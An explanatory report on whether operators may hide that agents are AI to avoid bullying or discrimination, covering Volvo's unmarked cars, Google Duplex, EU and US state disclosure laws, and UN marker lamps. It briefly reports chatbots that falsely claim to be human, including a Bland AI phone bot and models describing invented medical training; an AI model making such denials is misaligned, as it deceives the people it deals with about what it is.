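# Hiding that an agent is an AI to avoid hostile treatment, and the duty to disclose it

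## What concealment, disclosure and hostile treatment mean

People often behave differently towards an agent once they learn that it is a machine. An agent here is any AI system that deals with people without a human steering each step, such as a self-driving car, a chatbot or a program that makes phone calls. Some people cooperate less with the agent, some rate its work lower, and a few attack it. Companies therefore have a reason not to disclose that their agents are machines. Many lawmakers want them to disclose it. Statutes require operators to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and some rules and proposals would put a special lamp on self-driving cars. This conflict predates today's language models, and a Swedish carmaker stated one side of it plainly in 2016.

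### Volvo's unmarked cars

In April 2016 Volvo Cars announced Drive Me London, a trial in which ordinary families would use self-driving cars on public roads. It was to start with a few semi-autonomous cars in early 2017 and grow to as many as 100 self-driving ones in 2018. Customers would lease the cars and switch on the self-driving mode on certain roads, including the M4 between Heathrow and central London, according to IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying*. Later that year Erik Coelingh, Volvo's senior technical leader, told the Observer that the cars would not be marked as self-driving. According to Highways Magazine, he was "pretty sure that people will challenge them if they are marked", by braking hard in front of them or getting in their way.

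Coelingh acknowledged that this was a guess. He expected other drivers to treat a marked car differently but did not know how, or how much, and he said it would be scientifically interesting to mark some cars, leave others unmarked and compare. Volvo decided to leave them all unmarked, "just to be on the safe side", so it could not test whether marking them would change how other drivers behaved.

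Press reports set his remarks beside a survey from the London School of Economics. For *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a study done with the tyre maker Goodyear, Tennant, Howard and colleagues surveyed 11,827 drivers in 11 countries online and held six focus groups with 48 participants in all. In the study's executive summary, the talk of drivers bullying autonomous cars comes from the focus groups, not from a survey percentage. One British participant predicted that the cars would stop and that drivers would "mug them right off" and "nip round". IBTimes UK overstated this evidence when it reported that aggressive drivers were likely to try to bully the cars out of the way.

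The researchers scored survey respondents on how cooperative or combative they were as drivers and on how open they were to autonomous vehicles. On average, the combative drivers were more open. A quarter of respondents admitted that they at least sometimes force their way into a merging queue, and 64% of that group fell in the more open half of the sample. Tennant and colleagues suggest that these drivers may see self-driving cars as easier to deal with than other humans. In *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars*, Hsu offers another explanation, that cooperative drivers may trust a car less when nobody in it can make eye contact with them at a junction. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, and few respondents had ever sat in a self-driving car.

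The London fleet seems never to have run. *Volvo's Drive Me takes detour on road to full autonomy* (Automotive News Europe, 2017) reported that by December 2017 Volvo had replaced its promise of 100 self-driving cars with a plan to involve 100 people over four years. They would start with "Level 2" assistance, the kind already on sale, which leaves a human driver in charge. London would come later. *Volvo dials down the hype on automated driving trial* (ETSC, 2018) reported that two families were in the original Swedish trial that January, and that the more advanced features would follow only in controlled settings such as a test track. In *Driverless cars in London*, a paper for the London Assembly, Lewis (2026) gives examples of the city's trials since 2018, which do not include Volvo's, and says that all the trials held by then had required a safety driver on board.

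The retreat to Level 2 also removed the question of marking, because a car with driver assistance has a human driver and leaving it unmarked misleads nobody. The question arises with an automated driving system (ADS), which does all the driving while it is engaged, without an attentive driver.

### Google Duplex and the demand for disclosure

Google met the opposite complaint in May 2018. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) presented a program that phones restaurants and hair salons to make bookings for a user. It could handle only a few narrow tasks of this sort, but it sounded human when doing them. Its engineers had added "hmm"s and "uh"s to cover the moments when the program was still processing, and people in Google's user studies found that these made calls feel more natural. In recordings that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played at a developer conference, the staff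 who answered seemed unaware that the caller was a program. One of them called it "sir", the NZ Herald noted.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called Google's Duplex demonstration "horrifying" because the program had not identified itself and Google had added hesitations to its speech. Google responded within days that it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in", as Meyer (2018) reports in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*. By late June, Duplex started its calls by introducing itself as Google's automated booking service or as the Google Assistant, and saying that it would record the call.

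Nakashima (2018), in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout*, reports remarks by Scott Huffman, the vice president in charge of engineering for Google's Assistant. Huffman said that people used to hang up on an early prototype with a computerized voice, and that the success rate rose with every step towards a more natural sound. People may have hung up because a stilted voice with awkward silences is unpleasant to talk to, whether or not it comes from a machine. The label effect is the change in people's behaviour caused by being told that an agent is an AI. To measure it, an experimenter has to hold the agent's behaviour fixed and vary only what people are told about it. Huffman's account does not isolate the label effect that Coelingh predicted, because Google changed the voice from one prototype to the next.

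Critics of Duplex asked for different kinds of disclosure. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford, wanted some notification that the caller was an AI. The law professor Tim Wu had already called in 2017 for "Blade Runner" laws against machines that copy humans and hide their identity. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson said that, at a bare minimum, a bot should answer truthfully when a human asks whether it is one. He also suggested a more radical option, that bots should have a recognizable voice, style or appearance. He thought a recognizable bot would be no less efficient and probably more so. If he was wrong, operators face a transparency–efficiency tradeoff, in which an AI achieves less with people once it discloses what it is.

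### Degrees of concealment

Disclosure means telling the people who deal with an agent that it is an AI, using words, a sign or a lamp. Concealment means leaving them to believe that it is a human or a human-operated machine. An operator can conceal an agent's nature in four ways, which differ in how much the operator contributes to the false belief.

The mildest form of concealment is to put *no marking* on a machine. Volvo's self-driving cars would have looked like any other XC90, and other drivers would have wrongly assumed that a person was driving, because cars have always had drivers. Nobody on the road could have asked the car, either. Hardware limits this kind of concealment because, as IBTimes UK pointed out, a roof full of cameras and sensors shows that a car is self-driving even without a sign on the door.

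*Silence* occurs in conversation, when the agent has an obvious opportunity to identify itself as an AI and does not take it. Silence matters more as machines become harder to recognize. Listeners could recognize an old-fashioned robocall without an announcement, but *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark of how people probe for AI identity, describes machine-written text as already indistinguishable from human writing and machine speech as increasingly so.

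With *human-like design*, the operator adds features that encourage people to think the agent is human, such as a first name, a human voice or a well-placed "um". In May 2026 the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) described a property-sales agent that combined such features with silence. In calls to a radio host in Brisbane, it gave its name as "Daniel" and did not at first disclose that it was an AI. She needed several minutes to work it out. It is hard to infer intent from a design, though, because the features that mislead people may also make an agent more pleasant to deal with, which is the reason Leviathan and Matias gave for theirs.

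*False denial* is an AI's claim to be human, especially in answer to a direct question. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) counts a question as direct if the answer settles the matter without further inference, as with "Are you an AI?" and "Are you a human?" NDTV, relaying a report in Wired, describes a phone bot from the San Francisco firm Bland AI that could lie about being human without instructions to do so. Whether a bot was told to lie matters for blame, so Wynne, in *Is This a Bot?*, tests language models in two situations, one where the operator orders them to hide their identity and one where nobody does but the task rewards passing as human.

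An agent can claim to be human without explicitly denying that it is an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) gives the example of models in a professional role that, when asked how they gained their knowledge, describe medical school and surgical residencies. It makes sense to count this as false denial even though no one has asked whether they are human, because they have made a false claim that could only be true of a human.

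The demands made of Google in 2018 fall at different points on this scale. Brynjolfsson's minimum would forbid an AI to deny being one but would let it stay silent. Brundage's notification would also require it to disclose what it is, and a compulsory robot voice would restrict human-like design. Duplex ended up announcing itself but keeping its "um"s. Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* argued that, with the announcement in place, nobody was deceiving the receptionist any more. That is right by the definition above, provided that the receptionist hears and understands the announcement.

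Google Assistant's 2018 call scripts may not always have made it clear that the caller was an AI. One included the line "I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client", followed by a sentence about the recording of "this automated call". The sentence about recording played only in American states that require such notice, so a receptionist elsewhere who had never heard of the product could have taken "assistant" for a job title. The sample scripts that Google later published for calls to businesses are plainer and use the words "automated service".

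### Who is told

An operator may disclose an AI to some people and conceal it from others, as Volvo intended to do with its self-driving cars in Britain. Car Keys' *Britain's self-driving Volvos will be unmarked to avoid being bullied* reported that Volvo was negotiating the scheme with Transport for London and Highways England, the bodies in charge of the main roads. The customers who leased the cars would also have known that they were self-driving. Only other road users would not have known.

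The *person dealing with the agent* is someone whose decisions depend on it, such as the receptionist who takes its call or a driver judging whether the car in the next lane will let him in. This excludes the user who sent the agent, who already knows it is an AI. *Bystanders* don't deal with the agent but are near enough for its conduct to affect them, like a pedestrian on the pavement or a colleague whose voice is picked up on a recorded call. They usually have no chance to ask, so for them disclosure has to be visible or audible without a request. Lewis cites a 2023 survey by the Institution of Mechanical Engineers in which 53% wanted driverless cars to carry both a special light and a written sign or image.

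A *platform* is the company whose service carries the agent, such as a social network or an online marketplace. It could require operators to register automated accounts and still show other users only a name. The *authorities* are regulators, road agencies and the police. Transport for London advises organizers of trials to give it details of the vehicles and drivers, the trial's aims and an emergency contact. Organizers can provide all of this without putting a visible mark on the vehicles.

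Coelingh's argument applies to only some of these audiences. Other drivers might bully self-driving cars by braking in front of them, but a road agency with a list of the cars' number plates would not, so the fear of bullying is no reason to hide anything from the agency. A confidential register, however, would not tell a motorist whether an AI is driving the car beside him.

### Exploitation, discrimination and harassment

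Hostile treatment here means any of three things that people do to an agent because they believe it is an AI. A driver who cuts in on everybody does not meet this definition when he cuts in on a self-driving car, because he would do the same to a human driver.

*Exploitation* is taking a selfish gain from an agent that one expects to cooperate or give way. For example, the focus-group participant who planned to "nip round" a self-driving car expected it to stop, which would save him a few seconds. The car's passengers would be delayed and braked suddenly, and the driver behind might have to brake too. If a collision followed, the manufacturer might also bear part of the cost, since Coelingh had said that Volvo would take responsibility for any crash in self-driving mode.

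*Discrimination* is rating, trusting or accepting the same conduct or work less because an AI produced it. An example would be a receptionist who hangs up at the word "automated" when the restaurant would have accepted the same booking from a human caller. Both the customer and the restaurant would lose the booking. Leviathan and Matias had suggested that Duplex could help people who are hard of hearing or who do not speak the local language, and those customers would find it hardest to call back themselves. Objecting to being recorded is not discrimination in this sense, because a human who recorded the call could expect the same objection. When a reporter objected to the recording at Google's demonstration in June 2018, a human operator called back in place of Duplex to finish the booking.

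*Harassment* is obstructing, abusing or damaging a machine without material gain. A man who stands in front of a driverless taxi to see how long it will wait is harassing it. The people inside cannot leave the scene, the owner loses fares and pays for any damage, and the traffic behind has to wait. Coelingh's worry covers both harassment and exploitation, since a driver might block a car to get ahead of it or for the fun of watching it stop, and the two can look the same from outside. A less timid car would remove the exploiter's gain but might still amuse the prankster.

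All of these are harms to people, so none of them depends on whether a machine can suffer. The people harmed often had no say in whether the operator disclosed that the agent was an AI.

### Social dilemma games

Exploitation is hard to study on real roads because nobody can see a driver's motives and a failed experiment may injure someone. Researchers therefore use social dilemma games, which they borrowed from economics and psychology. In these games, usually played for small sums of money, each player earns more by acting selfishly, but everyone earns less if they all do so than if they all cooperate.

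Two players start with £10 each. Without knowing the other's choice, each decides whether to keep the money or give it to the other player, and the experimenter doubles whatever a player gives. If both give, each ends with £20. If both keep, each ends with £10. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the keeper with £30. Each player therefore ends with £10 more by keeping, whatever the other does, but if both keep, they end with half of what they would have had if both gave.

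Games are useful for research on AI because the experimenter controls the partner. The experimenter can tell one group of players that their partner is a human and another group that it is an AI, while keeping the partner's moves identical. Any difference in how often the groups give money is then an effect of the label. The cooperation experiments with AI partners use this basic design.

Experimenters can also ask players what they expect the partner to do, which helps to separate two motives that lead to the same choice. A player who expects the AI to keep its money may keep her own for fear of ending with nothing. If she expects the AI to give, as she would expect of a human, but keeps her money only when the partner is an AI, fear does not explain the difference. She is exploiting, in the sense defined above, a partner she believes to be generous.

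Merging traffic has a slightly different structure, which game theorists call chicken. A driver gains by pushing in only if the other car yields, and if both push in, they crash. Expectations about the other car matter more here than in the money game. If a label shows that a car always brakes, a driver can push in safely, even if he has no less regard for machines than for people. Volvo's fear rested mostly on that mechanism, while the money game is better at detecting a loss of scruple. Neither game largely captures harassment, because the harasser gains nothing that an experimenter could enter as a payoff.

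## What the law requires chatbots to disclose

In 2018, Google responded to critics by having Duplex announce that it was automated. A company that launched the same program in the European Union today would be legally required to disclose this, and at least fourteen American states have passed disclosure rules for some kinds of chatbot. The laws differ most in what triggers the duty. Some cover any conversation with a chatbot, while others require disclosure only if the operator intends to mislead, only if a reasonable customer would mistake the chatbot for a human, or only if the customer asks.

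### The European Union's general duty

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A provider can break the rule without intending to deceive anyone, and nobody has to prove that the system fooled anyone. It can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

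Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which appeared two weeks before the duty took effect, a system falls within Article 50(1) if it meets four criteria:

- It is an AI system. A traditional out-of-office email or a rule-based quick reply does not count.
- Its provider intends it to interact. The person and the system must be able to exchange information or actions in both directions, which rules out a spam filter.
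- The interaction is direct. If a customer-service employee uses an AI tool to draft replies, then properly reviews them and sends them herself, the customer is dealing with the employee.
- The other party is a human being. Exchanges between two programs fall outside the article if their output is not meant to reach a person.

These guidelines do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

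Agents that book tables, negotiate or buy things for a user meet the criteria whenever they deal with other people. They must disclose that they are AIs and on whose behalf they are acting. If providers cannot know in advance whether their agent will deal with a person, the European Commission expects them to build and instruct it to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

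Providers must give the notice by the first interaction, and one prominent notice is usually enough. Reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as financial or health advice, conversations with children, and AI companions that users may become attached to. Providers can choose the form of the notice, but the European Commission rules out several forms on their own, including a clause in the terms and conditions, a general statement that "services on this website use AI", a tone at the start of a phone call, and a vague reference to an "assistant". Duplex's 2018 introduction as "the Google Assistant", which also didn't name the client, would probably fail today.

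### The exception for obvious machines

Providers do not have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI when this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. People may know that chatbots exist without recognizing one when they encounter it. If the audience includes children, elderly people or others who are less likely to realize they are dealing with an AI, the provider cannot rely on the exception.

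The guidelines' examples of obvious AI include a coding assistant available only to professional developers, a diagnostic tool for trained health professionals, and the computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game. Their examples of AI that is not obvious include a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal, lifelike avatars in virtual reality, and helpdesk chatbots whose replies a customer may mistake for a human's.

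This exception is of little use to an operator who wants to hide that an agent is an AI. Hiding it helps only when people might believe the agent is human, and in those cases it isn't obvious that the agent is an AI.

A second exception covers systems that the law authorizes for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI that goes undercover in a chat room. It does not cover chatbots that the public uses to report crimes. The Act also excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research. Researchers who build a talking AI to test whether people can tell it from a human therefore do not have to disclose that it is an AI, although research ethics rules still apply. Experiments on the label effect often need the same exemption. A company that tests a commercial product on the public is not exempt, because the exclusion for testing before launch does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

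### Delivery robots and driverless cars

The European Commission lists humanoid robots and robotic pets as examples of interactive systems. It does not mention delivery robots or driverless cars, but its definitions may be broad enough to cover them. Interaction can be physical, and both the person's input and the system's response can be actions. Providers also have to consider people who happen to be in the public spaces where a system operates.

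The guidelines require an exchange of "a genuine conversational or responsive character". Suppose a pedestrian on a narrow pavement steps aside for a delivery robot and waves, and the robot drives past her. This looks like a two-way exchange of actions, though the robot's maker intended it to carry groceries. The robot probably meets the guidelines' description if it speaks to her or asks her to press the button at a crossing, but hardly does if it just brakes for her exactly as it would for a dustbin.

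The exception for obvious AI may make this argument unnecessary for delivery robots. Visible mechanical parts count towards obviousness, and Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives a dancing robot as an example in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026). But a pedestrian who sees a robot may still not know whether an AI or a remote human operator is steering it, and the guidelines do not address this uncertainty.

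An unmarked driverless car like Volvo's is much less obviously an AI system, because close resemblance to a human-driven car counts against obviousness. However, Article 50 probably does not apply to cars at all. Article 2(2) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts high-risk AI systems in products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 50. This exemption covers a driving system that is a safety component of an approved car. Vehicle law then determines whether the car has to carry a sign or a lamp.

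### California, Maine and Utah

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 50(1), and state laws have very different triggers. California's bot law, passed in 2018 and in effect since 2019, depends on the operator's intentions. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is also to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously does not violate the section.

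An enforcer therefore has to show what the operator intended, and a chatbot's human first name would be weak evidence of that. The law also defines a bot narrowly, as an automated account on a website or app, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill to widen the law. A program that makes phone calls, like Duplex, does not fit the definition. As introduced, the bill would have required every bot to identify itself before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked what it was. A committee held the bill in August 2025, according to the California Legislature's record of *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), so it did not change the older wording.

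The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids using a chatbot in trade with consumers in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human, unless the consumer receives a clear and conspicuous notice. The test is the impression the chatbot gives, regardless of intent, so the same chatbot could need a notice if it is named "Daniel" but not if it is named "OrderBot". The statute lists no exempt products. It also sets no time for the notice and no interval for repeating it, as the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*.

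Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction generally has to disclose it only if the customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to know. But people who work in occupations that need a state licence or certificate must disclose it at the start of a high-risk interaction, such as one that collects health data or gives advice that someone might base a major personal decision on.

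Utah's consumer-protection division can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation, but it cannot take action over a missing disclosure if the chatbot clearly identified itself as AI at the outset and throughout the conversation. The Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025) separately requires mental-health chatbots to identify themselves as AI before a user first gets access, when the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks.

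### Companion-chatbot laws

A newer group of state laws covers "companion" chatbots, broadly those that can act as a friend or partner and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Legislators were mainly worried about children and users who talk about suicide, so disclosure is only one part of these laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with such laws on 1 September 2026. Maine and Utah bring the number of states with some chatbot disclosure statute to at least fourteen. More are likely to follow, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

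The duty to disclose falls on the operator, whoever makes the chatbot available to the public, even if another company built the underlying model. *Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) divides the twelve laws by whether operators must always give notice or only when a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. The table shows what operators must disclose to adult users.

| State | When notice is due | Repeated for adults | In force |
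|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Always | Every three hours | 5 November 2025 |
| Colorado, Rhode Island, Washington | Always | Every three hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | Always | Every three hours | 1 July 2027 |
| Connecticut | If a reasonable person could be misled | Every three hours, or a permanently visible notice | 1 January 2027 |
| California | If a reasonable person could be misled | No fixed interval | 1 January 2026 |
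| Hawaii | If a reasonable person could be misled | No fixed interval | By September 2026 |
| Oregon | If a reasonable person could be misled | No fixed interval | 1 January 2027 |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | If a reasonable person could be misled | No fixed interval | 1 July 2027 |

According to Morrison Foerster (2026), Connecticut allows the option of a permanently visible notice. New York does not require the opening notice more than once a day. For users under 18, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii and Washington shorten the interval between notices to an hour. Repeating the notice makes sense for someone who talks to a companion chatbot all evening and may stop thinking of it as a program, but it would make no difference in a two-minute phone call.

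An unconditional rule avoids disputes over whether a reasonable person would have been misled. Those disputes get harder to settle as chatbots become more lifelike and users more familiar with them. But the unconditional laws are not necessarily broader, because each applies only to the chatbots it defines. Eichen and Leong describe the definitions in Georgia, Hawaii, New York, Oregon and Rhode Island as the narrowest. In those states, a chatbot counts as a companion only if its makers designed it to simulate a sustained relationship, which includes asking the user emotional questions unprompted.

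The laws in California and Washington cover chatbots capable of sustaining a relationship, even if their makers didn't intend them to. These probably include many general-purpose chatbots. The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover publicly available AI services that mainly simulate human conversation. Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut in this broader group, while Eichen and Leong consider its law closer to California's.

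Most of the twelve laws exempt customer-service chatbots, internal business tools, video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. In Georgia and Washington a customer-service chatbot can lose its exemption if it sustains a relationship or elicits emotional responses. Users can sue in California, Oregon and Washington, but the other nine states leave enforcement to the attorney general. Colorado's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and every output of the chatbot counts as a separate violation.

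### Bans on claiming to be human

A chatbot that discloses it is an AI at the start of a conversation can still claim to be human later. The Washington State Legislature's bill on companion chatbots therefore also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot "from claiming to be human, including when asked". Eichen and Leong find the same duty in Connecticut's law and conclude that operators will need safeguards that work even during role play. Morrison Foerster also reports the Connecticut duty without limiting it to children. Tobey and colleagues disagree, writing that only Washington's rule protects users of all ages and that the equivalent rules elsewhere cover minors.

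The "reasonable measures" standard applies to the operator's precautions, so a single false denial despite good safeguards would not necessarily break the law. An operator who ordered the chatbot to pose as a human would have no defence. Other states forbid false denials in particular situations. Hawaii forbids them when a user seeks or receives help in a suicidal crisis. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that, from 1 January 2027, New York will bar developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with children.

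In the EU, a provider must ensure that its system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks. The European Commission adds that the system should also disclose this unprompted if the conversation suggests that the person is confused. This is stricter than Brynjolfsson's 2018 minimum, which covered only direct questions.

Utah's general rule is closer to that minimum. The Utah Code also bars a business from defending itself against a consumer-protection claim by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement. The business is therefore liable whether or not it told the chatbot to make the statement.

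California's 2018 law does not separately ban bots from denying that they are bots. Such a denial breaks the law only if the other conditions are also met, including that the bot is trying to influence a sale or a vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited Bland AI's phone bot as a reason for reform. In a mock call for a dermatology office, the bot had agreed that the patient would not find out she was talking to an AI. The call did not involve a sale or take place on a website.

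### Federal law and pre-emption

The Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive commercial practices, already applies to some chatbots that state disclosure laws don't cover. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the Act will often require companies to disclose a chatbot. It does so if the chatbot's presence is both unexpected and material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does about a product. State laws against deceptive trade practices work the same way.

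Congress could also override the state laws with a federal statute. In the meantime, President Trump's administration has pressured the states. According to Baker Botts (2026), an executive order of December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah legislators that their proposed AI Transparency Act was "an unfixable bill". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to win in court.

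The administration has been more sympathetic to laws that protect children. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that it asked Congress not to pre-empt state rules against harmful chatbot interactions with children. The article also reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the GUARD Act, which could set national standards for companion chatbots and displace state standards. In June 2026, a House Republican and a House Democrat published a broader draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

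None of this had become law by late October. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) described Congress as doing little to regulate AI while the states continued to legislate. So operators preparing for the laws that start in January 2027 cannot count on a federal statute to exempt them from disclosure.

### A shop's support chatbot

The differences are easiest to see in an example. An online shop for hiking boots has a support chatbot called Emma, which runs on a language model and appears next to a photograph of a woman. A customer writes that his boots have not arrived. Emma apologizes, finds the parcel and promises delivery on Thursday, but never says it is an AI.

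**European Union.** This breaks Article 50(1). The chatbot meets all four criteria, and the exception for obvious AI does not apply because the European Commission gives helpdesk chatbots as an example of systems that need a notice. The photograph makes it even less obvious that the chatbot is an AI. If the shop had the chatbot developed and runs it under its own name, the shop is the provider and has the duty to disclose. If a software company sells the finished chatbot under its own brand and the shop uses it unmodified, the software company has that duty. The shop would need no notice if an employee properly reviewed each reply and sent it herself.

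The shop probably breaks Maine's law as well. A human name, a human face and fluent replies could easily lead a reasonable consumer to think that Emma is an employee. To comply, the shop could give a clear notice or make the chatbot so plainly mechanical that nobody would be misled. The statute sets no deadline for the notice, but leaving it until the end of the conversation would be risky, because by then the customer has already dealt with the chatbot believing it was human.

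Under **Utah** law, the shop has done nothing wrong so far. If the customer then types "Am I talking to a real person?", the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI. A vaguer question, such as "Who is this?", might not count as a clear and unambiguous request, and the shop could argue that "Emma" was a lawful answer. The rule would not cover a script that doesn't use generative AI.

California's 2018 law does not forbid this conversation, because tracing a parcel is not an attempt to sell anything. The result could change if Emma recommended a more expensive pair and claimed to have worn them across the Alps, because a shop that designed its chatbot to say such things would be hiding that it is a machine in order to deceive customers about a product. The companion-chatbot laws in California and Washington both exempt customer service. According to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*,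 Washington's law leaves out the prompts that appear on company websites. The general rules on deceptive practices still apply, so failing to disclose the chatbot could be unlawful if customers did not expect one and would have acted differently had they known.

The shop could keep the name Emma and comply in all four places by permanently displaying the label "AI assistant, not a human" beside it.

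### Mistreatment as an excuse

None of these laws exempts an operator from disclosure on the grounds that people would treat the AI badly. Article 50(1) has only two exceptions, one for when it is obvious that the system is an AI and one for criminal investigations. The second shows that EU lawmakers were willing to permit concealment where disclosure would defeat a system's purpose, but only for fighting crime. Maine's statute has no exceptions. Utah's safe harbour protects businesses that disclose more than they must, and the exemptions that Eichen and Leong list for companion chatbots depend on the kind of product, not on how its users behave.

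The EU rule is partly meant to change how people behave. The European Commission explains that people should know they are dealing with an AI so that they can adjust their trust and avoid relying on it too much. If customers trust a chatbot less after the disclosure, that is at least partly the intended effect. The Commission makes no exception for chatbots that face insults or sabotage, though it did not have such treatment in mind.

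Under American law on deceptive practices, a fact is material if it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. If a company defends hiding that its agent is an AI by showing that many customers hang up or refuse to buy once they know, it also provides good evidence that the fact is material and that the company has to disclose it. This reasoning does not apply to people who are not consumers, such as a motorist who cuts in on a driverless car.

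In some places, operators who fear hostile treatment can legally stay silent, though for reasons unrelated to hostility. Utah lets them wait until a user asks whether they are talking to an AI. In California, a museum that hid that its online guide was a bot only because visitors like to insult bots would not break the 2018 law, since it would not be trying to sell anything or influence a vote.

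## Rules and proposals for marking self-driving vehicles

Article 50 of the AI Act probably does not apply to approved cars, so any requirement that self-driving cars in Europe be recognizable as such would have to come from vehicle law, which does not yet include one. United Nations negotiators spent much of 2026 on a draft regulation for a blue-green lamp that is lit while an automated driving system is in control, and in October they still disagreed about the colour. A few governments have already made their own rules.

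### Walsh's red flag law

*Turing's Red Flag* (2016), by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, proposed a law for all autonomous systems. It would require designers to make such a system "unlikely to be mistaken for anything besides an autonomous system", and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The name refers to Alan Turing, whose imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a human, and to Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle on the road.

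Walsh thought drivers would find a car easier to predict if they knew it was autonomous. They could count on it to stop when the lights changed and not to pull out at a four-way junction when it lacked the right of way. But the same knowledge would also help a driver who wants to cut in.

### The draft UN regulation

European countries, Japan and many others approve vehicles under common UN Regulations, which working parties of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) draft in Geneva. The United States and China have their own systems. The lamp's colour comes from *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), a voluntary guideline that SAE International, an engineers' association, first issued in May 2019.

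In UNECE's *FRAV recommendations on AV external signalling* (2022), UN experts recommended requiring no lights beyond those of a manually driven car, but writing uniform rules for a status lamp in case some countries wanted one. OICA, the international association of carmakers, was uneasy about letting each country mandate, allow or forbid the lamp, but the current draft still lets each country decide.

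The details came from GTB, an expert group on vehicle lighting. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), draft specifications from June, proposes turquoise lamps at the front and rear of cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheelers, and on the sides depending on the vehicle's length. The front lamp would shine at 50 to 300 candelas by day and 10 to 125 by night, and the rear lamp would be dimmer. Both would be fairly faint, since a daytime running lamp has to reach 400 candelas.

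The lamps would come on automatically, and only in fully automated mode. The specifications prohibit a manual switch, so a person in the driving seat could not turn the lamps off to avoid trouble from other drivers. She also could not turn them on while driving herself, which she might otherwise do to use her phone without police stopping her.

The lamp would show only that the system is driving, not whether the car had detected a pedestrian or was about to stop. Korean researchers have tested displays that do give such information, and the UN task force on the lamps discussed their results in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, projected messages cut the time pedestrians took to decide whether to cross by 3.64 seconds, but this is evidence for the displays rather than the lamp.

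According to UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), the Japanese vehicle laboratory NTSEL told the same meeting that it wanted marker lamps because they would improve social acceptance, make traffic management and enforcement easier, and help emergency vehicles get through. In enforcement, for example, a man reading his phone behind the wheel may be breaking the law if he is driving, but may be doing nothing wrong if the car is driving itself. An officer at the roadside cannot tell which is happening without some signal from the car.

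The UN's lighting experts considered who should be able to see a signal for the police, since it need not be visible to everybody. In October 2025, France, Japan, the experts' chair and the European parts suppliers' association all backed lamps visible from every direction, for pedestrians as much as for the police, according to UNECE's *TF AVSR* (2025).

### Disputes over the draft

Front and rear lamps are "mandatory" in the June specifications, but by September GTB's draft set installation requirements for them only "if fitted". Under that wording, a carmaker could leave the lamps out unless a national law required them.

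A country could also ban the lamps, and the task force's chair proposed a footnote to make this explicit. According to UNECE's *ADS marker lamps*, a car's lamps would have to stay off in such a country even while the system was driving. If France required the lamps and Britain prohibited them, a self-driving car would have to switch them off on its way to Britain through the Channel Tunnel.

The proposals differ on what should happen in countries that have no rule about the lamps. Under the chair's comments for the September meeting, the lamps would light up wherever a country does not disallow them. Another proposal, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would activate them only in countries that require them. Many legislatures may never address the question, so the default could matter more than the right to opt out.

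A trailer hides the back of the self-driving lorry that pulls it. Japan, France and OICA want the regulation to cover trailers. The chair has suggested removable brackets, so that hauliers could fit the lamp to a trailer in countries that require it.

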